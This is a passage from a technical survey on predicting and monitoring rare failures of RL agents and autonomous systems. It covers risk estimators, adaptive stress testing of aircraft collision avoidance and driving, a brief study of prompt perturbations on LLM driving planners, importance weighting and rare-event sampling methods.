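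This inference has a gap because an estimate passes the test if it is within a factor of three of the true rate. An estimator that never sampled the poses behind half of the failures could therefore pass by returning half the true rate. The team found a similar advantage at other tolerances, but those results don't measure recall either.

The search results allow a more direct calculation. Suppose an alarm flags the 1% of poses with the highest scores. In one experiment, the search chose the best of only 1,000 poses, and its choice would almost always have been among that 1%. The median humanoid then failed once in 173 runs, or about 636 times as often as in random testing. But choosing the best of 1,000 can't make any pose more than 1,000 times as common as it is naturally. The flagged poses must therefore account for at least 636/1,000 of all natural failures, so

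recall ≥ 64%.

By the same reasoning, the driving predictor has a recall of at least 20% if it flags 1% of tracks. These figures are rough because they combine medians over five agents, but they are lower bounds on the recall of natural failures, which very few experiments in this field can provide. They apply to policies very close to those in the log, where the team's assumption that failures stay related is easiest to satisfy.

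### Why over-estimated risk is worse for an alarm

The humanoid alarm would still be impractical. Flagging 1% of runs means 1,100 alarms for every natural failure, or about 1,700 for every failure caught, since recall is 64%. If a warehouse robot stopped for each false alarm, its owner would soon switch the monitor off. In a search, a false positive wastes only one simulated run. The median search ran 32 of these, which took a few minutes, before finding its first failure.

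Over-estimated risk adds to the problem because some of it changes the order of the scores. If every score were too high by the same factor, the search would be unaffected and the alarm would need only a new threshold, as in the earlier example of the ramps. On the humanoid task, however, the predictor compares each pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training log. When none of them is close, the formula pushes the score towards 0.5, which is 55,000 times the median agent's failure rate. This is useful in a search because it sends tests to unexamined poses. But an alarm would go off at every unfamiliar pose, and resetting the threshold could not separate the harmless ones from the dangerous ones.

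*Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a safety critic, a network that estimates whether an action will lead to failure, and uses it to veto risky actions. Early in training, the critic overestimated the risk, predicting failure for most actions and vetoing most of the safe ones. Its estimates seemed to improve when its training data became more like the behaviour of the policy in use.

### Repeating the search on other agents

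Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, repeated the search on a simulated car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. When only the car's speed varied, random testing took 10,738 runs on average to find a failure, and testing with the predictor took 6. When the grip, size and position of a patch of road also varied, the averages were 22,252 and 36. The speed-only task is an easy test, since ranking the runs by speed might have worked nearly as well.

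They also found that the predictor's quality varied a lot with how training progressed. An agent can get worse before it gets better, so its earlier failures may be of little use for predicting how the final version will fail. Limiting the size of each training update to make progress smoother had little effect. The training stage in θ therefore does not reliably indicate how fragile an agent is.

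Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested how useful knowledge of a system's failures remains as the system improves. They trained an adversary to cause failures by choosing disturbances, such as a pedestrian's sudden changes of speed, and let it reuse what it had learned against earlier versions of the system. The versions were ten training stages of an agent that moves around a grid in one experiment, and cars with a blind spot that shrank from 30 degrees to 6 in the other. The old knowledge gave the adversary a head start, but a smaller one as the system improved. Retraining only the last layer of the previous adversary's network often gave worse results than starting from scratch. An adversary that learned when to rely on each old solution, while also learning a new one, needed up to 50% fewer training steps on the grid and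 less than a tenth as many in some of the driving tests.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023) found a much smaller speed-up in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. They trained classifiers on the logs of a parking agent, a walking humanoid and a driving agent, and used each method to propose 100 starting conditions. Random testing found about one failure on each task. Uesato and colleagues' search found 13 in parking, 5 in driving and about 1 for the humanoid. These agents failed in roughly 1% of random tests, so even a perfect predictor could have found only about 100 times as many failures as random testing. The logs were also much smaller, with 194 to 270 usable failures each.

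Biagiola and Tonella did better by starting from old failures and altering them step by step to raise the predicted risk. Their most productive version found 27 failures in parking, 4 in the humanoid task and 42 in driving. Simply replaying old failures found 31, 1 and 13, which made it the best method for parking but of little use for the humanoid. Training the agents on easier tasks left few useful failures to replay. In that setting, replacing the yes-or-no label with a measure of how close each run came to failing raised the number of failures found from 3 to 12 for the humanoid and from 3 to 10 for driving, but made no difference for parking.

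Biagiola and Tonella's classifiers would have made poor alarms, because their recall on held-out training runs was 17% for parking, 48% for the humanoid and 12% for driving. They chose these classifiers deliberately, since a search can miss most failures and still be useful as long as the ones it proposes are real.

A search can also keep finding the same failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) kept the classifier but rewarded the search for proposing starting conditions unlike its earlier ones. The new search found up to 83% more distinct failures in driving and 40% more in parking. The classifier had evidently given high scores to kinds of failure that the earlier search missed.

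### Testing on the final agent's own failures

None of these experiments measured how well a predictor separates the final agent's failures from its successes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for the same three tasks in *DreamTest*. They ran the final agent again from starting conditions in the training log, which showed how many logged outcomes had changed. They then scored predictors against both the old and new outcomes.

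| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agent's failure rate | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Logged failures that became successes | about 60% | about 59% | about 38% |
| Final agent's failures that the log recorded as successes | about 30% | about 57% | about 44% |
| Classifier's AUROC on logged outcomes | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Classifier's AUROC on the final agent | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
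| World model's AUROC on logged outcomes | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| World model's AUROC on the final agent | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The classifier's AUROC hardly changed, even though many individual outcomes did. For the humanoid, chance may explain most of the changed outcomes. Of 10,658 starting conditions, 439 went from failure to success and 406 from success to failure, and two runs of the same unreliable policy would also differ about equally in both directions. The same poses remained risky. In parking, 71 outcomes changed from failure to success and only 20 from success to failure, so the agent had improved. AUROC was no lower there either, though each test set had only about 14 natural failures.

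The classifier was already mediocre on the training log, so its weakness was not mainly a failure to transfer. The world model in the table had more to learn from, because it learns how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond at every step in the log, rather than mapping a starting condition directly to an outcome. It then generates several imaginary runs from the starting condition and averages their predicted chances of failure. For driving, removing the imaginary runs cut the area under the precision–recall curve (roughly the average precision over all levels of recall) from 0.39 to 0.18 on logged outcomes.

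Even the world model is far too imprecise to use as an alarm. Its average precision was 0.12 for the final parking agent, even though that agent fails about 1,500 times as often as the median humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested. Xu and colleagues use the model's scores only for ranking, because they trained it on an artificially high share of failures. They could measure its performance on natural failures directly because their agents still fail often.

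Unfamiliar surroundings lowered AUROC more than the change of policy did. When the target parking slot had never been the target in training, the classifier's AUROC was 0.43, worse than chance, and the world model's was 0.63. On the most winding fifth of roads, the classifier scored 0.60 and the world model 0.75.

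## What do adaptive stress testing results show?

In the experiments described so far, agents failed because they were half-trained or noisy. Adaptive stress testing (AST) makes a finished policy fail by changing its surroundings or its inputs. An algorithm controls the wind, the pedestrians or the sensor errors in a simulator, and searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The policy itself usually stays the same, so AST shows how the deployed policy responds to unusual disturbances. A monitor trained on these failures would not have to transfer to a different policy, but it would have to transfer to different disturbances, because the search picks ones that seldom occur in ordinary use.

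### How the search works

The standard formulation comes from Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Let s_t be the state of the simulator at step t, including both the system and its surroundings, and let x_t be the disturbance at that step. A model of ordinary conditions supplies its probability, p(x_t | s_t). If the run ends at step T, the task is to

maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T being a failure.

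The probabilities matter because most systems will fail if their surroundings are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into another car at the last moment, but a developer learns little from simulating that crash.

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning chooses the disturbance x_t at each step and receives a reward of ln p(x_t | s_t). At the end of the run, it also receives a fixed bonus, often zero, if the system has failed, or −d if it hasn't. The *miss distance* d measures how far the run was from a failure, such as the closest approach of two aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one gives the highest total reward.

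Suppose the warehouse robot takes three steps. At each step it gets no push with probability 0.9, a light push with probability 0.09, or a hard push with probability 0.01. A light push counts as one unit and a hard push as two, and the robot falls once it has taken three units. Let the bonus be zero and d be 100 for each unit short of three.

| Pushes | Outcome | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
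| None | Three units short | 0.729 | −300.3 |
| Light, light, none | One unit short | 0.00729 | −104.9 |
| Light, light, light | Fall | 0.000729 | −7.2 |
| Hard, light | Fall | 0.0009 | −7.0 |
| Hard, hard | Fall | 0.0001 | −9.2 |

At first the adversary pushes at random, and most runs score about −300. A run with two light pushes scores −105, so the search moves towards runs with more pushing and soon finds a fall. After that, the best runs differ only in likelihood, and the adversary settles on one hard push and one light push.

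Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the disturbances it has tried as a branching tree. At each branch, it follows the disturbance with the highest total of average reward so far and a bonus for being rarely tried. After reaching the end of the stored tree, it finishes the run with random disturbances. If the simulator's internal state is inaccessible, the search chooses seeds for the random-number generator instead, and returns to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. Engineers can therefore test software they have only as a compiled program.

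Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the most likely failure puts an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound applies to each sequence separately, so the total probability of failure can be higher. In the example, the most likely sequence that ends in a fall has a probability of 0.0009, while all such sequences together have a probability of 0.0061, nearly seven times as much. Koren and colleagues also warn that AST needs accurate models of everyone and everything in the scenario, and that the search can get stuck on a failure that is only locally optimal.

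### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known application is to ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace TCAS, an older system. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes and counted an encounter as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. For encounters between two aircraft, a model fitted to radar data supplied the starting positions and the probabilities.

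The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 encounters in which three aircraft converged on one point. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. When the search found nothing, the team could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed a near-collision.

Lee and colleagues then sorted the near-collisions by hand. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so each then manoeuvred towards the other. In others, a pilot at first did the opposite of what ACAS X advised, or suddenly dived at an aircraft that was about to pass. The team thinks sudden dives are even rarer than its model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier warning that real pilots get about nearby traffic.

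One group of failures matched a problem that the developers of ACAS X already knew about and were working on. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two. ACAS X then issued advisories for all three to hold the same vertical speed, and they converged without gaining any vertical separation. This is good evidence that AST can find a failure mode that matters outside the search, though it doesn't show what share of natural failures belongs to that mode.

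The search also could not find collisions caused by a radar error or by a pilot who ignored the advice, because the simulator's sensors had no noise and its pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. Yet Lee and colleagues list surveillance noise among the reasons some risk of collision will remain.

In a *differential* version of AST, two simulators run in parallel from the same random seeds, each with a different system. The adversary's reward is higher when the first system fails and the second keeps the aircraft well apart. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

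| Sought | Near-collisions among 27,000 paths | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

In one encounter, TCAS gave its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, and then reversed them. The pilots' delayed responses made the aircraft cross twice more, and they nearly collided. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and didn't change them, and the aircraft passed safely. A monitor trained on TCAS would have been wrong to predict a failure for ACAS X here. We can't tell from the counts how often this would happen, because the search targeted encounters in which the two systems differ.

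### How the set-up decides which failures appear

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a neural network that steers a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using a camera on its wing. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. An adversary could then alter every pixel by up to a fixed limit. Random noise hardly affects such a network, so the team used a verification tool to calculate the noise pattern within the limit that would change the steering most. Once a second, the adversary chose only how strong the noise should be and which way it should steer the aircraft.

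With a limit of 0.027, the adversary could not push the aircraft off the taxiway. With a limit of 0.04, it steered left every time and succeeded in 11 steps. At 0.035, steering left was not enough, so the adversary first turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. When it could choose from six disturbances instead of two, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway. A monitor trained on these runs would learn to associate failure with a steady drift, a single swerve or a growing oscillation, depending on the test settings the developers chose.

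The search with six disturbances missed a more likely failure. The six included both disturbances from the simpler search, so the adversary could have repeated the earlier failure. According to the log-likelihoods that Julian and colleagues report, that failure was about 10⁴⁴ times as likely as the one the larger search found.

The likelihoods are also doubtful, because they depend only on the size of the largest pixel change. A pattern calculated to fool the network gets the same likelihood as random noise of the same size. When the team replaced each calculated pattern with the most damaging of 5,000 random ones, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline.

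Still, the search revealed a real weakness in the network, which was much easier to fool when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. When the aircraft started from different points along the taxiway, the same adversary pushed it off only if it crossed at a gap. A monitor could use this, since the gaps are there whether or not anyone has tampered with the image. But if its training failures all contained the calculated noise, it might learn to detect the noise instead, just as a robot's monitor might learn to detect jitter.

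Driving experiments show that the choice of search method affects which failures are found. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. They divided the possible starting positions and speeds into 32 groups and ran several methods from the centre of each. Tree search found a collision from 21 of the centres, and a neural network trained separately for each centre found one from 30. Tree search therefore missed collisions from at least nine centres. A single network trained on the whole range found collisions in all 32 groups when it could try several starting points in each. It also found the most likely collision of any method.

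The "most likely" failure is again identified using a substitute for probability. Koren and Kochenderfer penalise each disturbance by its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, so one disturbance of four standard deviations gets the same penalty as four disturbances of one. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, the four small ones are about 400 times as likely, because the logarithm of the probability falls with the square of the distance. The penalty therefore makes sudden shocks look more likely than they are.

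Developers sometimes want to find severe failures as well as likely ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a commercial program, still in development, that turns a flight plan into a path for the autopilot. The adversary chose the winds and waypoints, and a failure was an inconsistency in the predicted path. Moss and colleagues changed the reward to depend on the severity of the failure as well. Their search found more failures than random simulation, and likelier ones, which helps engineers find bugs. But because the reward favors severe failures, they are over-represented in the examples a monitor would be trained on. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ships.

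### What a monitor would learn from these failures

None of these studies trained an alarm on AST failures and counted how many natural failures it caught. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, came fairly close. They took driving states from random simulation and from AST runs, asked people to label the dangerous ones, and trained a classifier on the labels. They used the classifier to guide a further search, but did not test it as an alarm. With the classifier, the median share of moments that broke a formal rule of safe driving rose from 21% to 32% in one of two scenarios. They had no model of how likely eight interacting drivers were to brake or change lanes, so their search had no probability term and favoured dangerous failures whether or not they were likely.

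Even with a perfect probability model, the search would return an unrepresentative set of failures. Suppose the warehouse robot can also trip on a cable, and the simulator models 200 places where its toe might catch, each with a probability of 0.0001. Trips then have a total probability of 0.02, which makes them more than three times as common as falls from pushes. AST would still return the hard push followed by the light one, because that sequence is nine times as likely as a trip at any one place. If the simulator divided the same cable into ten places, each would have a probability of 0.002, and AST would return a trip. The type of failure AST returns can therefore depend on how finely the simulator divides the disturbances.

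Saving many failures instead of one helps only if they differ. The 28 near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found under ACAS X came from only ten encounters. Importance weighting may correct the proportions of the failure modes that the search finds, but it can't add modes that the search missed or the simulator leaves out.

The labels cause a separate problem. The adversary keeps disturbing the system until it fails, so its runs show what *can* happen from a state, whereas a monitor needs to know what usually happens. Let f(s) be the chance of failure from state s under ordinary disturbances, and let w(s) be the chance if an adversary chooses every disturbance with no regard for likelihood. If s′ is the state that follows disturbance x, then

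f(s) = the average of f(s′) over x, weighted by p(x | s)

w(s) = the largest value of w(s′) over all possible x.

An average can't exceed the largest value, so working backwards from the end of the run shows that w(s) is never below f(s). How far apart they are depends on how unlikely the worst disturbances are. In the example with three steps, they are very far apart:

| State | Worst case, w | Most likely route to a fall | True chance of a fall, f |
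|---|---|---|---|
| No pushes yet, three steps left | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0061 |
| One light push, two steps left | 1 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| One hard push, two steps left | 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

A monitor that had learned the worst case would raise an alarm before the first step of every run, and 99.4% of its alarms would be false. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because the monitor would give all three states the same score.

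The third column, which gives the probability of the most likely failure AST could find from each state, is more promising. An adversary trained on the usual reward learns to estimate this probability. Every figure is too low, but they rank the states correctly, so a developer could set a sensible threshold on them. The ranking could still be wrong if one state had a single likely route to failure and another had hundreds of unlikely ones, as with the cable.

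Relabeling AST's states as described earlier, but switching off the adversary instead of the noise, would be a more reliable way to use AST. After a hard push, the robot would fall in 19% of the continuations, which would give the monitor plenty of failures to train on without it learning that every push ends in a fall.

The collision avoidance system ACAS X is itself an alarm, so it shows the drawback of this kind of caution in practice. Lee and colleagues say that its designers could make it intervene earlier to protect against a sudden dive, but it would then issue more alerts in ordinary traffic. They consider such dives too rare to justify much of an increase. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS, and in other sets it reduced the risk of a near-collision by 17 to 54%. It issued fewer alerts partly because it waited longer, which also explains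 some of the rare encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. A designer who tuned ACAS X only on the failures AST found would see the benefit of earlier alerts but not the extra alerts in ordinary traffic.

### Carrying the search to a new version

A developer who has searched one version of a system for failures will want to reuse the results on the next version. In their driving and grid experiments, Corso and Kochenderfer reused the adversary's value function, a network that estimates how much reward each disturbance will eventually bring. The third column of the table above suggests that such a network could also serve as a rough failure monitor, although they used it only to search for failures.

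The experimenters measured the adversary's head start before any new training, its final performance, and the number of training steps it needed to match an adversary trained from scratch. Two of the four problems used the improving systems described earlier, and the head start shrank from version to version. The other two used systems that were about equally competent but behaved differently. In the grid, the walls and goals moved and the agent adopted a new route. On the road, the cars' blind spots faced in different directions, and the experimenters chose nine cars for which an adversary trained on one did badly against another.

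| Problem | Head start from earlier systems | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, different layouts | The smallest of the four, but grew with the number of earlier systems | More at first; up to 50% fewer with a learned translation |
| Driving, different blind spots | Grew with the number of earlier systems | Fewer with the translation than without it for many cars |

The translation consists of two linear transformations, one that converts the new system's state into a form that suits the old network and one that adjusts the network's output values. For example, if the new grid were a mirror image of the old one, the transformations could flip the position and then flip the recommended moves back. Reusing the old networks on the different grids without these transformations was slower than starting again. The transformations also improved the adversary's final performance on both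 problems.

The blind-spot results suggest that two systems can need different monitors even if an engineer would describe their failures the same way. All of these cars fail by hitting a pedestrian they can't see, but a value function learned from a car with a blind spot on the left gives high scores to pedestrians on the left. Used unchanged as a monitor on a car with a blind spot on the right, it could raise alarms about pedestrians the car can see and miss the ones it can't. Learning the translation requires runs of the new system, though AST can generate those in simulation.

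### Language models as drivers

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) used the results of an AST search to issue warnings. The policies were small language models that read a written description of motorway traffic and chose whether to accelerate, slow down, change lanes or carry on. The adversary froze the traffic at one moment and altered the prompt. It could remove the cars' speeds or positions, add noise to the numbers, shuffle the details, remove worked examples, or ask for a more aggressive driving style. These options allow 240 prompts for each moment.

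For each altered prompt, the team sampled five decisions from the model and rewarded the adversary for making them vary. They searched 20 moments of traffic and stored the results. To judge a new moment, the monitor finds the stored moment with the most similar description and checks the five altered prompts under which decisions varied least. If decisions varied even under those prompts, it predicts that the model will be uncertain in the new moment.

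The team compared a search of all 240 prompts with two searches that covered about a quarter of them. The table gives the monitor's AUROC.

| Model | Full search | Partial search, long sequences | Partial search, short sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Dolphin | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Qwen's score after a full search is encouraging, but the other results are erratic. For the other two models, a partial search gave the best monitor, which is hard to explain except by chance. The tests covered roughly 55 moments, and Llama was uncertain at 82 to 91% of them, so its monitor could raise a false alarm at no more than about ten. Chakraborty and colleagues also acknowledge that 20 stored moments are too few to resemble everything a driver might meet.

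The test labels came from the same kinds of altered prompt as the training data, and they recorded whether the model's decisions varied, not whether the car crashed, so the monitor was not predicting natural failures. A model that is unsure whether to slow down or change lanes may be safe either way. If the model chose to accelerate into the car ahead five times out of five, its decisions would show no disagreement, and this monitor would have no basis for flagging them.

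## Can importance weighting or rare-event simulation correct the mismatch?

Half-trained agents and adversarial searches produce plenty of failures, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting is meant to correct this by giving less weight to runs that the perturbation made more common and more weight to runs it made rarer. It is one form of *rare-event simulation*, a family of methods for studying events that ordinary simulation seldom produces. The correction is exact on average, but for a system that makes more than a few dozen decisions per run, it often leaves almost no usable data. Other methods in the family leave the policy unchanged and change how simulation time is allocated.

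### The weight of a run

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the deployed policy chooses action a in state s, and let q(a | s) be the same probability for the perturbed policy. The probability of a whole run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the state that follows. The starting state and the physics are the same for both policies, so those terms cancel when we divide one policy's probability by the other's. This leaves the weight of the run τ:

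w(τ) = [π(a_0 | s_0) / q(a_0 | s_0)] × [π(a_1 | s_1) / q(a_1 | s_1)] × … × [π(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1}) / q(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1})].

The developer needs a log of the actions and both policies' probabilities for them, but no model of the floor or the robot's joints. Weighting also recovers the natural proportions of the failure modes that occur in the data. In the earlier example with two modes, the perturbation made trips 12.5 times as common and losses of balance 2,450 times as common. The weights would average 0.08 for trips and 0.0004 for losses of balance, which would bring trips from 2% of failures under the perturbed policy back to the natural 80%.

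The first use of the weights is to estimate the deployed policy's failure rate from n perturbed runs:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of w(τ) over the runs that failed.

The second is to train the monitor, by multiplying its loss on each run by that run's weight:

training loss = (1/n) × the sum of w(τ) × (the monitor's loss on τ) over all runs.

On average, this equals the loss the monitor would have on the deployed policy's own runs.

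For a monitor that scores a state in the middle of a run, the weight has two parts. The ratios up to that state correct for how often the deployed policy reaches it, and the later ratios correct for what happens next. If the developer saves the state and lets the deployed policy finish the run, every later ratio is 1, so only the first part remains.

### How the weights degenerate

Weights are useful only if they are fairly even. If one run in a thousand has nearly all the weight, the other 999 contribute almost nothing. The *effective sample size* measures this:

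n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single run has all the weight. Since the weights average 1, n_eff is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight.

Suppose that the deployed policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to a joint command, and the perturbed policy doubles this to 2s. For a noise value a, the ratio of the two probability densities is

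w(a) = 2 exp(−3a² / 8s²).

A step with no noise gets a weight w of 2, and a step with noise of 4s gets 0.005. The mean of w² under the perturbed policy equals the mean of w under the deployed policy, because multiplying by w turns an average under the perturbed policy into an average under the deployed policy. That mean is 2/√1.75, or about 1.51. The noise is independent from step to step, so the mean squared weight of a run is 1.51 raised to the power of the number of steps.

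| Steps | Factor by which the effective sample shrinks | Runs needed for an effective sample of 100 | Typical weight (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 151 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 62 | 6,200 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 950 million | 95 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The warehouse robot issues fifty commands a second, so the last row covers one second of walking with noise on a single joint. With independent noise on 20 joints, the effective sample size would shrink by a factor of 3,900 at every step.

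The last column shows why the estimates are usually too low. The average weight is still exactly 1, but almost every run has a weight close to zero, and the average depends on extremely rare runs with enormous weights. An experiment of any practical size will probably contain none of these runs.

Milder noise shrinks the effective sample size less. If the perturbed policy has only 10% more noise than the deployed one, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 2.1 over 50 steps and about 2,100 over 500 steps. But noise that mild produces few extra falls. Uesato and colleagues' risk estimator changed only the starting condition, so each run had a single importance ratio and the loss did not grow with the number of steps.

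Weighting the action noise can't work if the deployed policy is deterministic, because that policy would never have chosen the noisy actions, so noisy runs have a weight of zero. Weighting works almost as poorly for a nearly deterministic policy. If its noise is a hundredth of the perturbed policy's, the mean squared weight is about 71 per step.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by perturbing the environment instead of the policy, as adaptive stress testing does. The weight has the same formula, with disturbances in place of actions.

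And, as with adaptive stress testing, no weight can restore a failure mode that is absent from the data.

### Learning where to sample

The figures in the table describe all runs, whereas an estimate of the failure rate depends only on the weights of the failed ones. A sampler aimed at failures can keep those much more even than doubled noise does. The ideal sampler would produce nothing but failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, and one run would be enough. Building this sampler requires knowing the failure rate already, but the *cross-entropy method* approaches it in rounds:

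1. Run the system many times with disturbances from the current sampler.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure, and keep the closest 10%, say.
3. Adjust the sampler to make those runs more likely, counting each by its importance weight.
4. Repeat until the runs kept are real failures, and estimate the failure rate from the weighted runs.

The usual version of importance sampling works poorly on long runs, because it has to draw a suitable disturbance for every step without using the current state. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that earlier extensions to sequences of decisions worked only for short runs and small sets of states. Corso and colleagues instead train a neural network to choose the distribution of disturbances from the current state.

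The test used a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps while random torques push it. The pendulum falls, either left or right, in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. Each method had 50,000 runs, and the table gives its average error as a fraction of the true failure rate.

| Method | One sampler | Two samplers | Four samplers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 103% | – | – |
| Cross-entropy, same distribution in every state | 52% | 25% | 34% |
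| Cross-entropy, distribution depends on the state | 51% | 10% | 14% |

The single samplers tended to find falls to only one side, so their estimates were about half the true rate. Over ten repetitions, the error of the state-dependent sampler had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. A developer who repeated the experiment as a check would have mistaken this consistency for accuracy. Another setup used two samplers, each specialised in one side.

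Corso and colleagues also tried a second algorithm that comes closer to training a monitor. It uses weighted data to train a network that estimates the probability of failure under ordinary conditions after each disturbance in each state. They used the network only to improve the sampler and did not test it as an alarm. With two samplers, the algorithm's estimate of the failure rate was off by 30%, apparently because each sampler attempted to cover both sides. In early trials, both algorithms failed when the disturbance had many dimensions.

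### Under-estimates that look precise

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the usual checks can fail to reveal a missed failure mode. For example, suppose that a sideways disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, and that the warehouse robot falls if the disturbance exceeds 4 to the right or 3 to the left. Falls to the right have a probability of 0.00003 and falls to the left 0.00135. A search finds only the falls to the right, so the developer centres the sampler at 4. About half of its runs fail, their weights are moderate, and the estimate settles quickly at 0.00003, which is 2% of the true rate.

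The sampler would produce a fall to the left about once in 800 billion runs. If one did turn up, its weight would be at least 485 million, and the estimate would jump to an absurdly high value. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes this jump. Missing the left falls altogether is more dangerous, because nothing in the results would look wrong.

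In a two-dimensional test with two failure regions, Arief and colleagues found that a simple cross-entropy sampler underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, while its estimated relative error was mostly below 5%. A sampler with two components did well, but in practice developers don't know how many components they need.

Their remedy, Deep-PrAE, gives up on an exact estimate and looks for an upper bound:

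1. Collect successes and failures with any search method, including a flawed one.
2. Train a neural network to separate them, then adjust its threshold until it marks a condition as safe only if the condition is milder in every respect than some recorded success.
3. Find the most likely point in each part of the region that it still marks as dangerous, and sample around all of those points.

The second step assumes what the paper calls orthogonal monotonicity, which means that making a failing condition more extreme in any respect never makes it safe. If that holds, the network is guaranteed to miss no failures, including natural ones. No other method here offers this guarantee. However, the network raises false alarms because it must flag every condition that is not provably safe.

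The assumption is plausible when one car follows another, because harder braking by the lead car is nearly always worse. Arief and colleagues tested such a case, with 15 random changes in the lead car's acceleration over a minute. They report that about 1,000 simulated runs, taking 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million, while random testing would take 3.7 months. The assumption is doubtful for a walking robot, which slips when there is too little friction and, in Sun and colleagues' experiments, tipped over its own feet when there was extra friction.

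### NASA's adversarial sampler

Adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure but doesn't estimate how probable that kind of failure is. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) adds that estimate. Lipkis and Agogino first train an adversary that recommends a disturbance for each state. They then run the simulator again with random disturbances centred on those recommendations. To correct for the changed sampling, they divide each disturbance's probability under the ordinary model by its probability under the sampler, and weight each failure by the product of these ratios. At each step there is a 5% chance of drawing an ordinary disturbance instead. This keeps each ratio from exceeding 20, because the sampler is always at least a twentieth as likely as the ordinary model to produce any given disturbance.

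Their test case is a small aircraft that drifts in gusty wind for ten steps and fails if it lands too far to either side of the runway's centreline. The exact failure probability is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, so random testing would take trillions of landings to produce one failure. After 25,000 training runs and ten million weighted runs, the estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low. Its standard deviation was 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, so an interval of three standard deviations around the estimate included zero. The limit of 20 per step doesn't prevent this wide spread, because the weight can still reach 10¹³ over ten steps. Lipkis and Agogino warn that a partly trained adversary consistently gives estimates that are too low, and that accuracy suffers in longer runs.

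Two years later, *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) replaced the weights with a Markov chain that starts from a failure the adversary found. At each step, the algorithm randomly changes the whole sequence of disturbances and reruns the system. If the system no longer fails, the algorithm rejects the change. If it still fails, the algorithm accepts the change whenever the new sequence is at least as likely as the old one, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new sequence's likelihood divided by the old one's. After enough steps, the chain has visited failures in proportion to how often they occur naturally.

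A monitor's developer needs this because the failures require no importance weights. In an example with a drone losing altitude, a related procedure also estimated the failure probability to within 13%, using about ten million runs for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹¹. In a second example, a programming error switched off a hovering drone's position control along the diagonals. Ten million random runs found no failure, but the chain produced failures repeatedly.

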